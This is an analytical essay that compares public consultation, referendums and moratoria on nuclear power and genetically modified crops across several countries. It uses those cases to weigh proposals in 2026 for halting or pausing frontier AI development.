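Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Similar kinds of people joined each movement, and similar alliances of companies and officials opposed them, so Kitschelt looked for an explanation in how each state worked. He asked how easily new demands could enter policy-making through parties, the legislature or interest groups, and whether a government could carry out the policies it chose. Carrying them out was easier where power was centralised, the state controlled the energy industry and the courts rarely interfered.

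| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | What opponents mostly did | What happened to nuclear plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Worked through parties and a referendum | A cap on reactors and a promise to phase them out |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings and lawsuits | Delays, higher costs and cancellations |
| France | No | Yes | Mass protests, some violent | Nearly all went ahead |
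| West Germany | No | No | Site occupations and lawsuits | Long delays and few new projects |

According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, France regulated reactors by decree and had no atomic energy law that set out safety principles, so opponents could sue only over mistakes in the licensing procedure. They sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and nearly always lost or had the case dismissed. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people protested at Creys-Malville, where the state was building an experimental reactor, and the protest ended in violence. The government didn't change its policy, and the movement never fully recovered. A Socialist government later allowed local referendums on reactors, but as Kitschelt notes, regional bodies could overrule them, and officials threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship.

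West German law required reactors to have every precaution that current science and technology allowed, and judges had to decide what that meant. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four sites. Protesters fought the police at one of them, Brokdorf, and both governing parties were divided over nuclear power. Officials issued no construction licences from July 1977 to July 1982, partly because they had started requiring companies to prove they could deal with the waste.

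The lawsuits worked by delaying reactors, which was expensive. When Kitschelt wrote, no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Kolb cites an estimate by Bald that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without court orders and changes to the safety rules. Some of the safety improvements were presumably worth the extra cost.

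Differences in public fear don't explain these results well. In the polls that Kolb collected from before Chernobyl, supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents in France, West Germany and the United States. French support was stronger, which probably made the government's job easier. The need for energy doesn't explain much either. France's weak energy sector gave its government a reason to protect the nuclear programme, but West Germany and Sweden also had comparatively weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power.

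Kitschelt and Kolb disagree about which countries were open because they define openness differently. Kitschelt calls Sweden open and West Germany closed, while Kolb's index rates them almost the other way round. Kitschelt's "open" mostly means that parties and officials will take up a new demand. Kolb counts features that let opponents block a policy, such as federalism, strong courts, second chambers and referendums. People who want more inclusion in AI policy usually mean openness in Kitschelt's sense, but openness in Kolb's sense delayed reactors in countries that already had them. The United States scores high on both, so opponents of frontier AI there can expect a hearing as well as many chances to obstruct it through courts, states and towns.

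### When objecting early was enough

Kolb compared eighteen industrial democracies in the years before Chernobyl. For each he calculated how far its nuclear programme fell short of what was planned:

$$D = 100 \times \frac{\text{reactors prevented}}{\text{reactors intended}}$$

A country that planned 20 reactors and ended up with 12 would score 40, because it fell 40% short of its plan. The strength of the protest movement had no statistically significant link with this score. Disagreement among political leaders had the strongest link, and whether the country already had reactors when the movement began also mattered a lot. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had only plans at that point, and none of them ever built a nuclear power station.

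Denmark is close to a textbook case of early inclusion. An electricity company announced its first large reactor in 1973, with the government's support. Campaigners asked for a public debate before any decision, and parliament agreed to delay the decision and fund an information campaign. In 1976 Prime Minister Anker Jørgensen learned from polls that most Danes opposed nuclear power. He declared that Denmark could introduce it only with broad public support, and parliament formally gave it up in the mid-1980s.

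An invented example shows why timing might matter so much. Suppose a reactor costs 100 to build and is worth 120 once it runs, and that overriding opponents would lose the government the equivalent of 40 in votes and policing. Before construction, going ahead is worth 120 − 100 − 40 = −20, so the government drops the plan. If it has already spent 60, only 40 of the construction cost remains, so finishing the reactor is worth 120 − 40 − 40 = 40 and the government carries on despite equally strong opposition.

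The inclusion claim holds only if early talks reveal an objection that the builder can fix cheaply. If a design change cut the cost of opposition from 40 to 10, the reactor would be worth 10 at the outset and the government would build it. Such fixes were probably less common with nuclear power than with gene splicing, because many opponents objected to reactors of any design. A project is easier both to change and to refuse at an early stage.

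Kolb's four countries were small, though, with more hostile publics and more divided leaders, and Norway had plenty of hydropower. Kolb admits that these differences make it hard to isolate the effect of timing. His score also counts every missing reactor as prevented, including those a government might have dropped because electricity use fell short of its forecast.

Sweden and the Netherlands consulted people after their first reactors were running. In the mid-1970s the Swedish government paid for study circles in which tens of thousands of people discussed energy, and many were still unsure afterward. The Three Mile Island accident led the parties to hold a referendum in 1980. All three options on the ballot would have ended nuclear power eventually. The winning option, with 39% of the vote, let the country finish and use twelve reactors first. It narrowly beat a proposal to close all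 reactors within ten years. Parliament set a deadline of 2010, but six of the twelve reactors are still running. A compromise seems to have replaced an abrupt halt, though the politicians who wrote the options deserve more of the credit than the study circles.

In the Netherlands, parliament agreed to a Broad Public Debate on energy. Supporters of nuclear power backed the idea because they hoped it would channel the resistance, according to Kolb. Most participants opposed new reactors. The government still decided in 1985 to build some, but shelved the plan after Chernobyl the next year.

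### Austria's finished plant

Austria built a complete nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, and never switched it on. The plant had all its permits by June 1978, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided to hold a referendum on whether to open it. *Austria’s 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, describes the money already spent as the best argument for opening the plant.

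On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted in a referendum against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. The vote against was 50.47%, or 1,606,308 people, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so about 15,000 people could have reversed the result by switching sides. The result surprised Austria's politicians, as the polling company GfK noted in *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980).

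Party politics probably decided such a close vote. The conservative People's Party had dropped its support for the plant in 1977, while the governing Social Democrats still backed it, according to House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote no. Kolb calls the outcome a sort of accident, since Kreisky's party had called the vote expecting to win. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election easily.

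Parliament then passed a law against nuclear power in December 1978. *After the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, calls this a prohibition, while Nonument says it only required the government to consult citizens before building any plant. The owners kept Zwentendorf in working order with 200 employees until 1985, so they seem to have believed it might still open. The plant cost them 14 billion schillings in total (about €1 billion). Austria put its ban into constitutional law in 1999.

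The Austrian government organised public debates between experts in 1976 and 1977, but by then the Zwentendorf plant was several years into construction. A referendum before building began might well have passed, since few Austrians were worried about reactors at that point. If it had failed, the country would have made the same choice for much less money. Zwentendorf is therefore a good argument for asking the public early, even if a refusal is just as likely.

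### Accidents, costs and Germany's exit

Orders for new American reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, which is often blamed for ending the growth of nuclear power in the country. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they later cancelled every order placed from 1975 on. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis and grew less than half as fast afterwards. Interest rates and construction costs were also rising.

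The political scientist Nichols concluded that utilities gave up reactors mainly for economic reasons. Kolb replies that protest helped create those reasons by lengthening construction and tightening safety rules. Both can be true, and nobody has a good way to measure how much protest contributed. But opponents can't have caused the fall in electricity demand, which gave utilities a reason to stop building power stations even without public opposition. The accident probably did more to keep reactor orders from recovering than to cause their decline.

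Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 drew attention to the risks of nuclear power worldwide, but governments reacted differently. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and their government closed its remaining plants, while France kept building. After Fukushima, Japan shut all its reactors for checks and has since restarted some. Germany closed its reactors permanently, although it has no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis.

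Germany had been moving away from nuclear power for a decade before the Fukushima accident. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies that each reactor would produce a fixed amount of electricity and then close. A 2002 law put this into force and banned new plants. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government gave the reactors twelve more years on average. Within days of Fukushima it suspended that extension and took the oldest reactors offline for three months. An ethics commission then advised on how to phase out nuclear power, and in June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the last reactors by the end of 2022. Three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

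German engineers learned little about their own reactors from the Fukushima accident. But Merkel faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks later, which the Greens won. The Greens had grown out of the protests of the 1970s, when the big parties kept nuclear power out of national campaigns. Kitschelt would call the party's rise a structural effect, in which people who can't get a hearing change the political system.

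This is the best evidence for the inclusion claim from the history of nuclear power, though the effect unfolds over thirty years rather than three. If Germany's main parties had made room for opponents of nuclear power in 1975, there might have been no Green ministers to negotiate the exit in 2000. But Sweden made room for opponents and also voted for a phase-out. France, where opponents had the least say, still runs most of its reactors. The French state could also act quickly against a reactor when it wanted to. In 1997 a new government that included the Greens decided to close the reactor at Creys-Malville, twenty years after the protest there.

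### Lifting a ban doesn't restart building

Several governments are now undoing their bans. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Sweden has dropped its phase-out and wants new reactors. In Switzerland, 58% of voters approved a 2017 energy law that banned new plants. Worries about blackouts and climate targets have since increasingly outweighed the fears that followed Fukushima, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*. In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban.

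Switzerland's parliament has backed lifting the ban on new nuclear plants, but the Greens plan to challenge the change, so voters will make the final decision (Dönmez, 2026, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). Michel (2026) was therefore premature in calling the ban history in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*. The bigger obstacle may be that nobody wants to build a plant. Axpo, which operates one Swiss plant and part-owns two more, says a single company could bear the financial risk only if the state took over most of it. Alpiq, another owner, says the question of building doesn't arise under current conditions. Two municipalities beside existing plants would welcome a new one, but Michel thinks it unlikely that any could open before 2045.

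A ban can have lasting effects even if it is legally reversible. Swiss voters may yet end theirs, but suppliers and engineers move on to other work in the meantime. High costs also deter builders in countries that never had a ban. The two reactors that a utility finished in the US state of Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

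American regulators decided early that GM crops needed no special law. From 1986 they used existing statutes and judged new plants by their characteristics rather than how they were made. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most GM foods like any others and let companies consult it voluntarily. Ordinary Americans had almost no part in these decisions. A few local campaigns opposed GM crops later, and Mendocino County, California, voted in 2004 to ban growing them, but by then about 85% of the country's soya fields were planted with GM varieties.

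Europe started with a separate law for GM organisms, and GM food arrived there at a worse time. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". That autumn the first American GM soya reached European ports, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing for a British research council, treats BSE and GM food as the same kind of failure. It criticises regulators for their narrow remit and for misjudging public opinion.

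In early 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a tomato purée that was clearly labelled as GM and cheaper than its rivals, and it sold well. The mood changed as Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against unlabelled GM soya and newspapers took up the cause. In 1998 and 1999, the supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. A supermarket loses very little by dropping an ingredient that customers can't taste, so retailers ended most sales without government intervention.

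Under EU procedure, if one country objected to a crop, ministers from all member countries had to vote on it. The Commission could approve the crop if the ministers failed to agree, and in 1997 it did so for an insect-resistant maize that nearly every government had declined to support. Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize at home. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any approval until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to do so. The Commission could still have overruled them, but it stopped trying.

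The EU never wrote its halt on GM approvals into law, but it was still a moratorium, with labelling and tracing rules as the condition for ending it. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for sale in May 2004. Meanwhile, the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay and that bans in six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel didn't decide whether GM food was safe.

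Ending the halt changed little about what EU farmers grow. They still plant almost no GM crops except one type of maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015, member states have been free to ban GM cultivation without claiming a health risk.

Europeans had just been through BSE, and a GM crop had to get past fifteen governments there, whereas in the United States it had to satisfy up to three federal agencies. Because both public fear and institutions differed, this comparison can't separate their effects as clearly as the one between French and German reactors does. But even if Americans had been just as afraid, they would have had fewer opportunities to block a crop.

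### Britain asks the public

In 2003 the British government held a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. Malcolm Grant, who chaired its steering board, wanted something better than ordinary consultation, which he called an "instruction and half-listen exercise" (Open University, *GM*). The government promised to take what it heard into account. But the debate's official aim, quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004), was to give the government information about people's views, which still counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

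Anyone could take part. People held between 400 and 700 local meetings and sent in about 37,000 feedback forms, according to the Open University. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, reports that 54% of those who returned a form never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, 13% wanted more research first, and 2% accepted them in any circumstances.

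These people had chosen to take part, so straight after the debate its evaluators paid the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people (Ipsos' *GM Food*). Only 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), and many of the rest took neither side. The forms asked about growing crops and the survey about food, but a gap this large suggests the forms exaggerated the opposition. In the same survey, 79% agreed that bodies separate from government should regulate GM food, a role that would largely disappear under a ban.

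The organisers concluded that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became, which would count against the inclusion claim. The evidence came mainly from ten small groups of people who had no strong involvement in the issue. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate, and its members looked into the subject in between. By the second meeting they were more worried about every common risk and more certain that nobody knew the long-term effects. But they were also more willing to accept some benefits, such as medicines and help for poor countries, so "harder" doesn't quite describe the change.

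Fewer than a hundred people took part in these groups, and there was no control group. Participants were also reading about GM during weeks of hostile press coverage, which may have affected them more than the discussions did. The members of Belgium's AI panel, by contrast, became less worried over three weekends. That study also lacked the controls to isolate the effect of deliberation, but together the two make it hard to believe that learning about a technology reliably calms people.

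Critics also complained that the debate came too late and went too fast. It took place seven years after the soya arrived and four years into the EU's halt. In another way it was too early, because the government had spent years testing how GM crops affected wildlife on real farms and published the results only after the debate had closed. On the pace, one evaluator told FoodNavigator that such exercises need careful design and mustn't be rushed. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) discusses how hard it was to judge the debate's success.

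In March 2004 ministers refused to approve GM beet and oilseed rape for the uses tested, and approved one GM maize with conditions. Later that month its owner, Bayer, withdrew the maize because the conditions and delays had made it uneconomic. The ministers' decision matched the farm trial results more closely than the feedback forms from the public debate, so it is difficult to attribute the outcome to the debate.

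### Would earlier inclusion have prevented the halts?

| Case | When outsiders had a say | What happened | Bearing on the inclusion claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| French reactors | Hardly ever | Building went on | Against |
| Danish reactors | Before any construction | Rejected | Against |
| Swedish reactors | During construction | Slow phase-out, later dropped | Partly for |
| Austria's reactor | Once it was nearly or fully built | Never opened | Unclear, but asking earlier would have been cheaper |
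| German reactors | Late, through courts and a new party | Delays, then a permanent exit | For, over decades |
| American reactors | At licensing hearings | Orders dried up | Little, since costs and demand explain so much |
| American GM crops | Hardly ever | Planting went on | Against |
| European GM crops | After imports had begun | Halt of about five years | For, if labelling came early |

France and the United States are easy to overlook, but they matter here because each pushed a technology through with little public involvement and had no national halt.

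European crops are the most promising case for the claim. The five governments that blocked approvals asked for labels and traceability, and approvals resumed soon after the EU introduced them. The EU could have done this in 1996, before the first mixed cargo arrived, and the tomato purée suggests that many shoppers would have accepted this. Greenpeace would still have objected and BSE would still have damaged trust, but with labels already in place, the five governments would have found it harder to justify blocking approvals.

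Danish opponents of nuclear power wanted no reactors at all, so improving the reactors would not have satisfied them. Some people similarly think nobody should build the next frontier model, and inviting them to take part early gives them a chance to stop it while stopping would cost little.

### Gene-edited plants

The EU has since written new rules for plants made with newer gene-editing methods. In 2018 its highest court ruled that these plants fell under the old GM law. The European Commission held a twelve-week public consultation in 2022 and proposed a separate regulation the next year. The European Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports. It entered into force in July and will apply from 17 July 2028.

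The regulation replaces a single strict rule with two rules, one lighter than the other. Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, and member states can still ban growing them. Parliament insisted that the lighter rule exclude plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

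Organic farmers lobbied throughout and won a ban on gene-edited plants in organic production, as well as labels on bags of edited seed so that farmers can avoid it. But they didn't get limits on patents, their biggest worry, and they still oppose the regulation.

Food from plants in the easier category will carry no label. Seed bags will be labelled, though shoppers won't see them, and a public database will list the varieties. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a consumer group, therefore overstates the problem when it complains of "invisible and undetectable" plants with no labelling or traceability at all, in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). But if unlabelled soya turned Europeans against GM food in 1996, the EU is taking a similar risk with a technology that may offer them gluten-reduced wheat and disease-resistant potatoes. If there is little backlash after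 July 2028, BSE and the surprise probably mattered more in 1996 than the missing label did.

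## Would a halt to frontier AI be a policy failure?

A halt to frontier AI would be a mistake if the next models were safe, or if inspectors could identify the dangerous ones. If neither is true, a halt might be the best policy available. The history of nuclear power and genetically modified crops can't settle this, because it shows when governments stopped a technology but not whether they were right to. People who argue about a halt mostly disagree about how large the danger is, whether anyone can tell safer models from riskier ones, whether foreign developers would continue, and whether a government could later end the halt.

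### The case against stopping

The Tony Blair Institute objects to moratoria mainly because they don't fix what people are angry about. Blocking a data centre, for example, doesn't help people who have lost jobs to AI. The institute wants governments to prepare for job losses, plan the energy supply that data centres need, act against specific online harms such as fraud, and build a profession of AI testers and auditors. It also wants quick, visible improvements to public services, which leaders could use to win support for larger reforms.

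This plan has almost no role for public participation. Citizens would get better services, and redress when an AI system harmed them, but the institute doesn't propose a citizens' panel, a consultation or a vote. It makes the claim about backlash but doesn't rely on inclusion as the remedy. That may be sensible, since the outcome mattered more than the procedure in the Swedish experiments. But improving public services, for example by renewing passports faster, doesn't show that a developer can keep the next frontier model under control.

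The institute also argues that frontier development will continue whatever any one country does. This is a strong argument against a moratorium in Ireland or Britain, but a weaker one in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes a case against a pause that does apply to the United States. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A halt would badly hurt his company, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but he also asks for a law that would slow Anthropic down. The law would require audits, put outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI.

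Anthropic has started with a small version of that limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) overstates this two-week wait and a delay to Anthropic's next model when it reports that the company was halting development of its most advanced models.

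### A danger that nobody can measure

Supporters of a halt argue that uncertainty about AI's risks justifies caution. In a Senate speech in December 2026, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He also wants to hold companies to their word. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

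In the same speech, Sanders compared AI to a restaurant that the health department would shut because it makes its customers sick. The comparison supports a narrower policy than his, because inspectors close only the restaurant at fault. It would support closing every restaurant only if people kept falling ill and inspectors couldn't tell which restaurants were to blame. Supporters of a halt think frontier AI is in roughly that position.

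An invented example shows how much depends on the inspectors. Suppose developers plan 100 new models. Ninety-nine are safe and worth 1 each to society, and one would cause a disaster that costs 500. If a test catches the dangerous model with probability $d$ and never fails a safe one, testing every model is worth

$$99 - 500(1 - d)$$

and a halt is worth 0. Testing beats a halt when $d$ is above about 80%. A person could therefore want a halt this year and audits next year without becoming any less worried, if the tests had improved. But if the disaster would cost 50,000, the test has to catch it 99.8% of the time. People who fear extinction won't be satisfied with fairly good tests.

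Nobody knows what $d$ is for today's models. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models get harder to oversee as they get more powerful. That weakens the case for relying on audits, though Purser still supports them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further than Sanders. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they expect a blunt rule to block few safe cases by mistake. Even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

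The campaign group Pause AI UK led hundreds of people through London in November 2026. One marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* wanted a moratorium on training larger systems until people could do it safely. There is no agreed test for "safely", so it is unclear when such a moratorium would end.

### How long is it worth waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the dangers of AI seriously but worries about the harm that waiting could do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that the race to superintelligence was like Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will otherwise die, and superintelligence might cure diseases and stop ageing.

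In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if a successful superintelligence keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If $x$ is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which means when $x$ is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

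The 97% figure depends on adding up years of life and ignoring who gets them. By the same arithmetic, a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would be slightly better than doing nothing, but hardly anyone would accept such a plan. The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which included future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

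His conclusions become less extreme once the model allows for waiting. About 2.5% of people in it die each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, another year of safety work is therefore worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about two percentage points. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is a few years or less. But if the risk starts extremely high and safety work barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of this model and still want their ban, because they would put different numbers into it.

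Bostrom mostly favors a late pause, in which developers move quickly to an advanced system, then spend months or a few years studying it before using it widely. He expects researchers to learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors. That is a reasonable guess, but it is an assumption of the model.

A late pause could also be hard to arrange, with rivals close behind. In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi stresses that the employees didn't ask for a slowdown now.

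Bostrom also warns that a pause could do more harm than good. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists among his worries that developers might work in secret or stockpile chips that let them leap ahead when the pause ends, and that the pause might lead people to give up superintelligence for good.

The Sanders and Casar bill gives some grounds for the last of these worries. Its permanent ban would cover even systems that someone could easily modify to match human abilities. If the new agency read the ban's definition broadly, developers could still be legally barred from building the next frontier model after the pause ended.

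### A right to refuse

Some people would object to advanced AI even if it were safe. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomes the tools the employees asked for but considers them inadequate, because it objects to the industry's aim of replacing human workers. Irreplaceable, the group campaigning to freeze AI, wants ordinary Americans rather than technology executives to decide AI's direction.

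The democratic argument behind these objections is that companies are imposing a huge change, and perhaps a risk of death, on people who never agreed to it. The public has the right to refuse, as a town has the right to refuse a factory that would make it richer. If people understood AI well and still said no, a halt would mean public engagement had worked as it should.

The Tony Blair Institute leaves little room for such a refusal, because it interprets opposition to AI as a sign that governments haven't yet shown they can manage it, not as a rejection of technology. A more competent government would surely reassure some people, but if officials interpret every "no" as a request for better management, the public has no way to refuse.

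For now, the argument is weak in practice because most Americans want AI slowed down but not stopped. A refusal would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. If superintelligence could cure them, a healthy majority would be voting to deny them their best chance. Americans would also be deciding for people abroad, although the developers already do that without a vote. These are good reasons to give any refusal an end date, so that voters can reconsider it.

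### Would other countries carry on?

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that an international agreement wouldn't hold, because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't. There were five recognised nuclear-armed states when countries ratified it, and four more have built the bomb since. The paper credits American protection, more than the treaty, with keeping allies from building their own. But four in more than fifty years is not many, given that President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. A better reason for pessimism is that software is much easier to copy than a bomb, so a single country breaking the agreement might defeat it.

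Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, expect Washington and Beijing to agree on a halt only after an AI accident kills many people. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also says the United States doesn't yet have the technology to check with confidence that China has stopped. This is a good reason to develop that technology now, whether or not anyone wants a halt today.

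An American halt might slow foreign developers a little even without an agreement, since they learn from American models and want American chips. Sanders and Casar would use export controls to slow them. A halt would also give those developers time to catch up, and nobody can say with much confidence which effect would matter more.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection, and didn't check users' ages. In April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after explaining more about how it used data, letting people object to the use of their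 data for training, and asking users to confirm their age.

The order cut off harmless users along with everyone else, but it produced changes within a month. The authority had listed its demands and could lift the order itself, and OpenAI could comply quickly and cheaply. A longer investigation took up the harder question of whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully, and led to a €15 million fine in December 2024, which OpenAI contested.

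Italy's experience may not apply to a halt on frontier AI. The order came from a regulator applying an existing law, not from voters. OpenAI also kept its customers elsewhere and could continue training models. A halt to training would threaten a developer's whole business, giving it much more reason to fight the policy.

### What the nuclear freeze won

In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, adapted from a book that calls for stopping the AI industry, recounts the campaign that followed. Activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts and won 59% of the vote. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze won almost everywhere. An estimated one million people rallied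 for it in New York in June 1982, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze. President Reagan opposed it, and the Massachusetts ballots could not force him to negotiate one. Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states, though voters had many other reasons to re-elect Reagan. Randy Kehler, one of the activists behind the first ballots, later regretted siding with politicians who had supported the freeze only to show their dislike of Reagan. By then the freeze had become a partisan issue, although it had earlier won in districts Reagan carried.

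Even very high salience wasn't enough. In December 1983, days after around 100 million people watched a television film about nuclear war, 24% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, more than any other problem. The questions differed, but only 3% chose AI data centres in October 2026, which suggests that opponents of AI are starting from much lower salience.

Historians and commentators disagree about whether the nuclear freeze campaign helped bring about the later arms agreements. The historian Henry Maar, whom The Nation cites, says public pressure made the peace of the late 1980s possible. Some evidence supports this. The movement privately alarmed Reagan's advisers, and in April 1982 he said on the radio that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%, which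 went well beyond a freeze.

Other explanations fit the same events. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted cuts partly because the Soviet economy was struggling to pay for the arms race. Reagan's defenders credit his military build-up. The United States began putting new missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, and a 1987 treaty removed them along with the Soviet missiles they were meant to counter. A freeze in 1982 would have left those Soviet missiles in place. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

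The nuclear freeze campaign probably changed how Reagan talked about nuclear war and made negotiating more attractive to him, but it is hard to show that it did more. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* goes too far when it says that a million people filled Central Park and that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink", since 1983, the year after the rally, was one of the most dangerous of the Cold War.

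### Freezing AI

Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners including a nurses' union, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a longer timetable than the slogan suggests, with a coalition built in 2027, AI made an election issue in 2028 and binding regulations in force by January 2030. That may be too late if AI is as dangerous as the campaign suggests. Phil Aroneanu, the group's director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He, at least, seems to see the freeze as a way to get regulation rather than an end in itself.

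The 1980s nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop at once, and many of their missiles could be counted by satellite. Irreplaceable is lobbying one government, and satellite images can't show what a data centre is training. Most of its listed partners are progressive groups, which could push Republicans away from an idea many of them now support, much as the freeze became partisan by 1984.

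The demand for a national halt on new data centres has had similarly mixed results. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reports that the sponsors also presented their bill as a way to allow time for federal rules. More than 500 organisations have joined the call for a national moratorium, according to *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams opinion piece by supporters. Congress hasn't passed one, but New York's governor announced a one-year moratorium in her state.

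### When would a halt be justified?

A halt can work as a bargaining step if the people who impose it say what would end it, and the other side can do it. Italy's order met both conditions. The Sanders and Casar pause meets only the first, because developers couldn't end it by changing their behaviour. They would have to wait for Congress to fund a new agency and for the president to staff it. Bargaining also requires opponents who would accept a deal, and people who reject the aim of replacing human workers may not want one.

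A halt is likely to become a lasting ban if its end depends on something nobody can demonstrate, such as proof that superintelligence is safe. It may also last if the officials who could lift it would be blamed for any later accident but get little credit for the benefits. An expiry date would help because Congress often fails to act, and the halt would then end by default. But it might end before anyone had a reliable test of safety.

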